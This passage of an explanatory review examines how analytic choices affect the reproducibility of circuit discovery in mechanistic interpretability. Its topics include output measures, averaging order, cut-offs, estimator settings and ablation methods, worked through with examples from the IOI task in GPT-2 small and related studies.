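# Reproducibility in circuit discovery: analytic choices, cherry-picking and publication bias in mechanistic interpretability

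## What circuit discovery does and what it means to repeat it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of the network's internal parts. Engineers design a language model's training, but they do not write the procedures the model ends up using, and they usually do not know what those procedures are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering these procedures as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. Circuit discovery is a common form of this work. Researchers look for a circuit, which is a small subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim carries out one particular behaviour.

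Most of the networks studied in circuit discovery are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. These heads and MLPs are the usual components of a circuit. Each component adds its output to a running sum that all later components read, so it has a connection, called an edge, to each of them. Finally, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it.

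### From a behaviour to a circuit

The standard example is a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have returned to it ever since, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in the same model.

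Circuit discovery starts with a set of prompts and a number that measures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and used the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small ranked Mary above John 99.3% of the time. Other papers report lower accuracy on the task, with 92% in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than producing "Mary" outright, and the prompts differ too.

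To find out which components matter, researchers also compare the original prompt with a corrupted one, which keeps the same form but removes or changes the information that decides the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that the sentence no longer had a single plausible recipient. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name, which left Mary and John about equally likely.

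Activation patching then runs the model on the original prompt while overwriting one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with the activation from the corrupted prompt. The component's importance score is the resulting change in output:

importance score = output with the component patched − output in the clean run

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5 and falls to 2.0 when one head receives its corrupted activation. The head's score is −1.5, which means it was helping the model choose Mary. A positive score would mean it was pushing the model towards John. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) use this definition in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, but they note that common tools often restore clean activations in a corrupted run instead, so readers need to know the direction of patching to interpret the sign.

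Exact scores are expensive. By Méloux and colleagues' count they take two runs of the model per edge per prompt, which for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small comes to about 65 million runs. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate:

estimated effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient here is the rate at which the output measure changes as the receiving component's input changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this method to edges, which is now called edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every edge. The estimate assumes that the output measure changes linearly, so it goes wrong where the response is flat near the clean prompt but steep further from it. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages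 the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. They settled on five points.

Each score applies to one pair of prompts, so researchers average the scores over the whole set of pairs. Méloux and colleagues argue that this makes circuit discovery a form of statistical estimation, because the analyst wants the average over all prompts of that kind but has only a sample.

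The analyst then selects edges from the graded list to form a circuit. Some analysts keep every edge above a threshold, some keep the top few hundred, and some add edges through a greedy search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents the ACDC algorithm, which scores and cuts edges in the same process. ACDC starts at the output, tests the removal of each incoming edge in turn, and permanently removes an edge if doing so worsens the match with the full model by less than a set amount.

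Wang and colleagues had no such algorithm and selected heads by hand. They patched the direct path from each head to the output, studied the heads with a large effect, and worked backwards through the network. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the circuit's main pathway, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, counting pairs of a head and a token position. Counting heads alone, it is 18% (26 of 144). They left all the MLP layers intact throughout, but when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

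### Testing a circuit, and comparing two

The usual test is faithfulness: how closely does the circuit reproduce the full model's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated, that is, when its activations give way to values meant to carry no relevant information? Mueller and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues both normalise the answer:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full-model score − fully ablated score)

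A value of 0 means the circuit performs only as well as the model with everything ablated, and 1 means it matches the full model. Values can fall outside this range.

The 87% that people quote for the IOI circuit is a raw ratio, not the normalised value this formula gives. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's 3.56. The gap is 13% of the full model's score, so the circuit reaches 87% of it. The raw ratio equals the normalised one only if the fully ablated model scores zero. If it scored 0.5, the normalised value would be 0.85; if it scored −1, the value would be 0.90. These differences are small, but they grow as the ablated score moves away from zero. Papers also differ in how they define faithfulness. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treat it as a distance, so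 lower is better.

Wang and colleagues were wary of relying on faithfulness. When they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still agree. They agreed when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was also about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, with a gap of 0.1.

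Comparing two circuits needs a different number. Jaccard overlap is the count of edges that both circuits contain, divided by the count of edges that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 100 edges contain 300 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is only 100/300, or 0.33, even though each circuit includes half of the other. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small would share about one edge, for an overlap of about 0.003, so 0.33 is far above chance. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still have low faithfulness, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour poorly.

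### Four ways to repeat a result

Whether a circuit "holds up" can mean at least four things, and a circuit may pass on one and fail on another.

Reproducibility is the narrowest sense of repeating a result, and means that the same code run on the same prompts gives the same numbers. Wang and colleagues released their code, so anyone can run it and check whether it gives 3.56 and 0.46. Different numbers would suggest a bug, an unrecorded random seed or a change in the software. Getting the same numbers rules out little, because rerunning the code also repeats any mistakes in it.

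Testing replicability requires new data, which for IOI means drawing fresh prompts from the same templates and repeating the discovery with every setting unchanged. This is easier than in most sciences; Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI prompts for their benchmark. Researchers do have to decide in advance which findings should recur. A new batch could give 87% faithfulness with a noticeably different list of edges, and whether that counts as the same result depends on whether the original claim was about the score or the mechanism.

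Robustness is whether a result holds under other defensible settings when the model and task stay fixed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed the IOI score under several such settings, including a different way of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. It is equally reasonable to take the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. The first method gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. The second averages 75% and 200%, which gives 137.5%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues found that the second method produces substantially higher figures. Using more prompts would not resolve this difference, which is why Méloux and colleagues distinguish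 sampling variance from methodological robustness.

Some evidence is reassuring. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to recover an IOI circuit in which every head was one that Wang and colleagues had already identified by hand, though Arthur Conmy is an author of both papers. But Conmy and colleagues also report that the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

A finding generalises if it extends to other models or tasks. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. It also had a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. This suggested something more complicated than the name movers of the smaller model, so the detailed account may not carry over even though the general outline did.

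### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered the problem of defensible settings earlier, and the vocabulary comes from them. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named the choices an analyst can make in collecting, analysing and reporting data "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a researcher could make four common choices: selecting among outcome variables, choosing the sample size, adding covariates, and reporting only some of the experimental conditions (PSU Psychology, *Questionable research practices*). Conventional statistics should produce a false positive in 5% of such experiments, but the rate was about 60% when all four were combined, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021).

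In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that analytic choices can be a problem even when researchers run a single analysis, rather than trying several until one works, and had their hypothesis in mind beforehand. The problem arises if they would have analysed the data differently had the data come out differently. In an example from Rubin (2017), a researcher drops a questionnaire item if it fits badly with the others in her sample. She runs one analysis, but she would have kept the item in a sample where it fitted, so her procedure contains both analyses and the data determine which one she runs.

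Choosing a test after looking at the data can raise the false-positive rate, even if the analyst runs only that test and conceals nothing. Suppose two independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, and she runs whichever looks more promising in her plots. If she always picks a significant one when there is one, her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

The same thing can happen in circuit discovery without any bad faith. An analyst might plot her first importance scores and see a few strong heads on most templates but no clear pattern on one. She might then drop that template as noisy, put the cut-off at a visible gap in the scores, compute faithfulness once, and report it. She could defend each decision, but with a different batch of prompts the gap might have fallen elsewhere, and she would have defended that cut-off just as sincerely. Her score benefits from choices fitted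 to the batch, and she can't know by how much because she never saw the alternatives.

Published methods leave a lot of room for this. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. Conmy and colleagues write that circuit researchers typically repeat their workflow with slightly different data or granularity "until they are satisfied with the explanation". This is a sensible way to explore an unfamiliar network, but it becomes a problem when researchers compute the reported faithfulness score on the same prompts that guided the exploration.

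The analogy with psychology has limits. Circuit papers seldom rely on a significance test, so the likely problem is more often an inflated score or an overly tidy circuit than a false positive in the strict sense. The model also stays fixed and new prompts take very little effort to produce, so an analyst can check fairly easily whether she has fitted her choices to one batch. But new prompts will not reveal a choice that raises the score on every batch, as the order of averaging does for IOI. To detect such a choice, someone has to run the alternatives and report the spread of results, a practice known as multiverse analysis.

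## Choosing what to measure and where to draw the line

Before running a patching experiment, an analyst has to choose an output measure. Much of the IOI work uses logit difference, but probability, KL divergence and accuracy are also defensible, and a component can look central under one measure and minor under another.

### One component under several measures

Suppose that ablating an attention head cuts the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 4 to 2. On this measure, the head accounts for 50% of the model's preference. Suppose also that the model can only answer "Mary" or "John". The probability of "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference, so it falls from 0.982 to 0.881, a loss of 10%. But a model with no preference would still give "Mary" a probability of 0.5, so the analyst might reasonably count only the probability above 0.5. If the corrupted run also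 gives 0.5, the loss is (0.982 − 0.881)/(0.982 − 0.5), or 21%. Accuracy does not change, because "Mary" is still the more likely answer.

KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the clean run's. In this example, the divergence is 0.073 when the head is ablated and 0.603 in the corrupted run, so ablating the head produces 12% as much divergence as full corruption.

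The choice of baseline matters for logit difference too. If the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of 0, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4 and the head accounts for half of it. If the corrupted prompt gives a difference of 4 in favor of "John", the gap is 8 and the same head accounts for a quarter.

These measures can rank two heads in opposite orders when there are several prompts, but not when there is one prompt with two possible answers, because then they all rise and fall with the logit difference (accuracy only coarsely). Suppose the clean logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another. Ablating head A lowers the first to 3 and doesn't change the second, while ablating head B lowers the second to −1 and doesn't change the first.

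| Output measure | Average effect of ablating head A | Average effect of ablating head B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0 points | 50 points |

Head A ranks first on logit difference and second on every other metric. It acts where the model was already confident, so a large change in logits barely changes the probability.

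Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logit difference is a more natural unit for a transformer than probability. The logits are close to a linear function of the running sum of component outputs, so a head can easily add 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do. It cannot easily add 20 percentage points of probability, because the effect of a logit change on probability depends on the starting point. They say that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

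Logit difference also cancels out anything that raises the logits of both names equally. Some heads may raise the logits of names in general, which makes "Mary" more likely without favouring it over "John". These heads help explain why the model outputs "Mary", but not why it outputs "Mary" rather than "John", so the analyst has to decide which of the two to explain.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the main weakness of logit difference is that a patch can score well by damaging the model. This happens when the analyst patches clean activations into a corrupted run. Suppose the clean run favours Mary by 3 and the corrupted run favours John by 3. A patch that merely breaks the model, so that it favours neither name, still moves the logit difference from −3 to 0, half the distance back to the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' logits separately.

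KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare against, and it increases when the output moves away from the full model's in either direction. However, it also increases with changes unrelated to the task, and it limits which methods can be used. Hanna and colleagues point out that EAP takes its gradient at the clean input, where the model is compared with itself and both the divergence and its gradient are zero, so every edge would score zero. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it also takes gradients at other points.

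With accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures, a component looks important if it pushes the answer over a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for GPT-2 medium on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", patching one layer at a time. The rank of the correct answer jumps at about layer 15 and hardly changes when other layers are patched. Probability jumps at about layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. An analyst looking for the layer that matters could pick either one, depending on the measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise prefers the fractional drop in logit difference to the share of predictions that a patch flips. Accuracy is more useful for a final check on a finished circuit, since people often care about whether the model gets the answer right.

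### Averaging over prompts

The order of averaging changed the IOI circuit's score, and it can even determine whether a circuit scores below the full model or well above it. If a circuit has logit differences of 3 and 1 on two prompts and the full model has 4 and 0.5, the ratio of the means is 89% and the mean of the ratios is 138%.

The two figures differ because the mean of the ratios weights every prompt equally, while the ratio of the means weights each prompt by the full model's score on it. In the ratio of the means, the first prompt therefore counts for 4/4.5, or 89% of the total, and the second for 11%. A researcher who wants to know how well the circuit does on a typical prompt has some reason to prefer the mean of the ratios, but it becomes unstable when the full model's score on a prompt is close to zero. If the model scores 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit scores 2, the ratio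 is 20,000%, and one such prompt among 1,000 raises the mean by 20 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues found prompts in the IOI data with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, extended up to 50%. They concluded that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average match may partly come from very high scores offsetting very low ones. No single average would show this, so researchers need to report the spread across prompts alongside whichever average they pick.

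### Zhang and Nanda's comparison and what followed

Zhang and Nanda (2023) described *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* as the first systematic study of how methodological choices affect activation patching. They restored clean activations in corrupted runs and varied the output measure, the corruption and the number of layers they patched at once.

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models recall facts, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", by processing them in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, comparing the effect of patching at the last subject token with the effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in another subject, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but only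 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77 respectively, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under logit difference. Readers shown only the 4.33 would be far more confident in the last-token hypothesis than readers shown all four ratios.

In their IOI experiment, Zhang and Nanda examined components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head). Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they corrupted prompts by swapping names, they detected both heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only 10.7 using probability.

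In the corrupted run, the model gave the original answer a probability of about 0.03. A harmful head can lower that probability only to zero, so no head could score below about −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was not detected. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the starting probability to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while logit difference could still detect both. An analyst who ablates heads in a clean run faces the opposite limit, since removing a harmful head cannot raise the probability above 1.

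The first of these two results also depends on the cut-off. Head 11.10 was about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so a cut-off of 1.5 would have detected it even with probability as the metric. The result with three unrelated names is stronger evidence against using probability, because the probability there is already so close to zero that a harmful head can barely lower it.

Zhang and Nanda also tested patching several adjacent layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. They compared the joint effect of patching a window of layers with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Patching windows therefore makes the effect look more concentrated than the single-layer results support. Zhang and Nanda suggested that patching a window may block corrupted information from flowing between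 its layers, or that the layers may do something together that none does alone.

Those three ratios were measured in probability, which could by itself account for some of this gap. Suppose two layers each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. With two possible answers, either layer alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, so the separate gains total about 0.20. Together they raise it to 0.50, a gain of 0.48. But the choice of measure can't explain all of the gap, because Zhang and Nanda report that windows typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across their combinations of measure, corruption and window size. They advised trying single layers first and describing any window result as a joint effect.

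Their general recommendation was to use logit difference and avoid probability. Later work has mostly kept the preference for logit difference but softened the advice against probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, confirms that logits can reveal components that demote an answer, and that converting to probabilities can make these components indistinguishable from inactive ones. It still uses both measures, on the grounds that they give complementary information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many measures and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. Neel Nanda co-wrote both guides, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

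Measures that agree can still miss components of a circuit. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment with swapped names, logit difference and probability each detected only one of the three name mover heads. Both measures came from the same patching runs, so neither could detect an effect that those runs failed to expose.

Heimersheim and Nanda call it an unsolved problem how to treat harmful components once an analyst has found them. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover all of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues respond by splitting faithfulness into two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards a circuit for doing well at the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so zero is best. If a circuit omits the harmful heads and reaches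 a faithfulness of 1.4, the extra 0.4 improves its CPR and worsens its CMD.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on the same benchmark, says that CPR is suited to finding the components that make the model good at a task, and CMD to finding the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Both scores use logit difference. Mueller and colleagues chose it based on Zhang and Nanda's evidence, but state that no measure is perfect and that the measure partly defines the task.

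### Cut-offs and circuit size

Once every edge has a score, the analyst has to decide how to rank the edges and how many to keep. The ranking method matters because a harmful edge has a large score with the wrong sign. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. They note that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better but omits important components that work against the answer.

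They then built circuits of 30 edges, 40 edges and so on up to 1,000, continuing to 2,000 if nothing smaller was faithful. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges (roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) that recovered at least 85% of its performance. If a researcher enlarges the circuit until it passes 85% and then stops, any circuit she reports will score about 85%, so the informative number is how many edges it took. Heimersheim and Nanda make a related point, that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

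Adding edges to a circuit can move its behaviour further from the full model's. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences that are ambiguous until a late word settles their structure. One circuit in the small model Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, and one in a Gemma model had 0.07, where 1 would match the full model. Lowering the cut-off to admit more components moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and with reversals. A researcher could therefore report a size at which faithfulness happens to be close to 1, and readers would not know that slightly larger circuits did worse.

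Mueller and colleagues deal with this by not choosing a size. They compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and join the results into a curve. CPR is the area under that curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the network. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses both scores and the same ten sizes.

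This stops researchers from picking a favourable size, but the formula still reflects a judgement about which sizes matter. It gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight, so circuits with 10% to 100% of the edges make up nine-tenths of the score, while the 1–2% range that Hanna and colleagues were aiming for makes up a hundredth. A method could be much better than others at finding small circuits and score almost no higher. The scores are therefore good for comparing methods across all sizes, which is their stated purpose, but they are little help in judging a particular 300-edge circuit. A researcher who wants to defend such a circuit should also show the curve around that size.

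### Perturbation strength and estimator settings

Some experiments corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words, and researchers have to choose how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the correct answer, which means the noise was too weak to corrupt the prompt.

Méloux and colleagues varied the noise in GPT-2 small over nine levels from 0.01 to 5 and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. The relative spread of the overlap, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean, peaked near 0.2. Around that level, some pairs of circuits agreed much more closely than others. Méloux and colleagues interpret each noise level as a slightly different question, since different components may handle small and large disturbances. That seems right, but few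 readers of a circuit paper would guess that its claim applied to only one noise level. The peak also doesn't show that 0.2 is the worst setting, because a lower average overlap can raise the relative spread even if the overlaps don't become more varied. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of noise levels and reporting how the circuit changes.

They also compared seven settings of the EAP family on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The settings differed in how they estimated each edge's effect, whether they combined prompts by sum or median, and what they put in place of removed activations. The table gives their results for IOI and for Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.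 Overlap is the Jaccard index between a setting's circuit and the median circuit, a reference circuit for the seven settings.

| Setting | IOI edges | IOI error | IOI overlap | Greater-Than edges | Greater-Than error | Greater-Than overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 3 | 0.69 | 0.286 | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, patching | 12 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 |
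| EAP-IG on inputs, median, patching | 6 | 0.69 | 1.000 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean by position | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, patching | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| Gradient at clean and corrupted points only, sum, patching | 9 | 0.69 | 0.071 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 |

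The lowest IOI overlap, 0.071, comes from comparing a median circuit of six edges with another of nine. They share one edge out of fourteen, and sharing a second would have doubled the figure. All seven IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and their errors were between 0.69 and 0.82, meaning their outputs differed from the full model's on more than two-thirds of the prompts. The low overlap therefore partly reflects tiny circuits that do not work, and good methods could still agree closely on a circuit that works.

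The Greater-Than results also have a problem, although they look like better evidence because overlap fell to 0.086 while the error was only 0.20. Five circuits with 10 to 23 edges all had an error of 0.20, and their KL divergences were the same to two digits. The five IOI circuits that used patching show the same pattern. This suggests that the chosen edges made little difference to the output, and that a circuit with no edges might have scored about the same.

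Overlap also falls automatically when circuits differ in size. In the base version of the same model, one setting produced an IOI circuit with 448 edges, while the median circuit had 7. Their overlap was 0.016, the highest possible for circuits of those sizes, so the large circuit contained all seven edges of the small one. On GPT-2 small, where the IOI errors were between 0.10 and 0.14, five of the seven settings had overlaps of about 0.7 or more with the median circuit, and the other two had overlaps of 0.391 and 0.042.

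In a summary for general readers, Méloux and colleagues write that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". The comparison supports this claim for lists of edges in the Llama models. It is weaker evidence that working circuits are equally unstable, because most of the large disagreements involve circuits that fail the task, differ greatly in size, or may contribute very little to the output.

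### A choice of question or a choice of answer

Many of these choices are legitimate because researchers ask different questions. A researcher who uses KL divergence wants to explain the model's whole output, while one who uses logit difference wants to explain its preference between two words. CPR and CMD also address different questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare methods on Llama 3.1, defines both scores, and explains that CMD measures closeness to the full model, so readers can see which question the comparison answers and decide whether they care about it.

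Choosing a measure becomes choosing the answer when a researcher sees several results, reports the most favourable one, and words the claim as though the others did not exist. In the example at the start of this section, the researcher could fairly write, "This head accounts for half of the model's preference for Mary over John, in logits." It would be misleading to write, "This head is responsible for half of the behaviour," because the same experiment supports 10%, 12% and 21% equally well. A researcher who makes the second claim may simply have left out the unit.

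Other choices are between ways of answering the same question. EAP and EAP-IG both estimate what patching an edge would do, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a researcher can find out which by patching a sample of the edges directly. She can't justify picking the one that gives the tidier circuit by saying it answers a different question. Cut-offs are harder to classify. "What is the smallest circuit that recovers 85% of performance?" is a real question only if she chose the 85% before seeing how performance varied with circuit size.

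Most of this is easy to disclose. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that computing another measure takes very little extra computation once the model has run, and they suggest keeping a table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that similarly reports six diagnostics for a circuit instead of a single faithfulness score. A wider table also gives authors more results to pick from selectively, so it helps only if they publish the whole table and say which measure they had planned to rely on.

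## Choosing what replaces the removed parts

An analyst who removes a component from a transformer has to replace its output with something, because every later component still takes that output as an input. The choice of replacement can change the component's score severalfold, even with the same prompts and the same output measure.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question the analyst can answer |
|---|---|---|
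| Zero | Zeros | How much does the component contribute in total? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | How much depends on what is different about this prompt? |
| Resample | The component's output on another prompt, often a corrupted version of this one | What changes if the component carries the other prompt's information? |
| Noise | The usual values plus random numbers, often added where the key words enter the model | Does the behaviour survive when the information is scrambled? |
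| Optimal | The fixed value that does the least damage on the task | How well could the model do without this component's information about the prompt? |

Suppose a head writes directly to the output, so no later component reacts to it, and adds 1.0 to the logit difference on the average IOI prompt but 1.2 on one particular prompt. Zero ablation removes the head's whole contribution, so its measured effect on that prompt is 1.2. Mean ablation leaves the average contribution in place, so the measured effect is 0.2. With resample ablation, the result depends on which other prompt supplies the replacement. If the head adds 0.7 on that other prompt, the measured effect is 0.5. Noise gives a different result on each draw. In a case this simple, optimal ablation would settle near the average and give an effect of about 0.2.

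Mean ablation can also hide such a head completely. If the analyst averages the effect over the same prompts used to compute the mean, a credit of 0.2 on one prompt cancels a credit of −0.2 on another, and the head's average credit is exactly zero. Computing the mean over corrupted prompts avoids this. If the head adds only 0.3 on average on the corrupted prompts, its average credit is 0.7.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* because they think a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. On their account, only deletion reflects the component's importance. Optimal ablation uses the fixed value that gives the lowest average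 loss, which keeps spoofing as low as any fixed value can. If a replacement doesn't depend on the current prompt, its average loss is an average of the losses from fixed values, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation, so none of them can do less damage than optimal ablation.

Li and Janson measured the gap by ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of that from mean ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. It was 89% of the loss from patching in activations from a matched corrupted prompt, which suggests that a well-made corrupted prompt also avoids most spoofing. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Scores from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with scores from corrupted prompts,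 compared with 0.59 for scores from zero ablation.

Whole circuits showed the same pattern. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had a loss 88% below the best under resample ablation, 62% below the best under mean ablation and 32% below the best under corrupted prompts. The first two differences are partly true by definition, so the 32% is more informative. Li and Janson also compare the hand-made IOI circuit with the best circuits found under each method. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has only 29% less loss than the hand-made one, while under the other methods even smaller circuits have 84–85% less. They count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the people who built the circuit understood the model well. That argument assumes the hand-made circuit is roughly right.

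### The corrupted prompt decides what counts as the task

Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that differs between the original prompt and the prompts that supply the replacement. Anything the two have in common passes through the ablated components untouched. The choice of corrupted prompts therefore decides what a circuit has to explain. Researchers have used at least three corruptions of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

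| Used by | Corrupted prompt | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | Mary and John went, Mary gave | Both names, and the fact that one occurs twice | Which name occurs twice |
| Hanna and colleagues | Mary and John went, Paul gave | Both names | The repetition |
| Wang and colleagues | Anna and Tom went, Paul gave | The sentence form, with names in the same places | The original names and the repetition |

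The next word in all three prompts should still be a name. A head that raises the logits of names in general would have much the same activation on each prompt, so resample ablation would leave it out of the circuit even if it was necessary, while zero ablation would include it. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to analysts who want the circuit to include the components that determine that the next word is a name, and mean ablation to those who want to assume that it is.

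The clearest evidence comes from a model whose correct circuit is known because it was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The model outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". Miller and colleagues examined an edge that runs from the input to an attention head. The model uses this edge only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation preserves this information and the edge can be removed, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the edge has to stay.

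Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested three discovery algorithms based on resample ablation, and the algorithms seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and rescored all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three recovered it perfectly. Both circuits are correct for the same model and prompts, so an analyst who compares an algorithm's output with a reference circuit needs to know which ablation produced the reference.

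A corruption can leave unchanged something more central than position. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task where the first token, a cue, determines whether the model should copy its answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Their corrupted prompts change the other tokens but keep the cue. A component that only read the cue would have the same activation in both runs and would never enter a circuit, even though the model cannot choose the right rule without reading the cue. This design was reasonable for comparing the two rules, which was their purpose, but would be a poor one for studying how the model chooses between them.

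### Activations the model never produces

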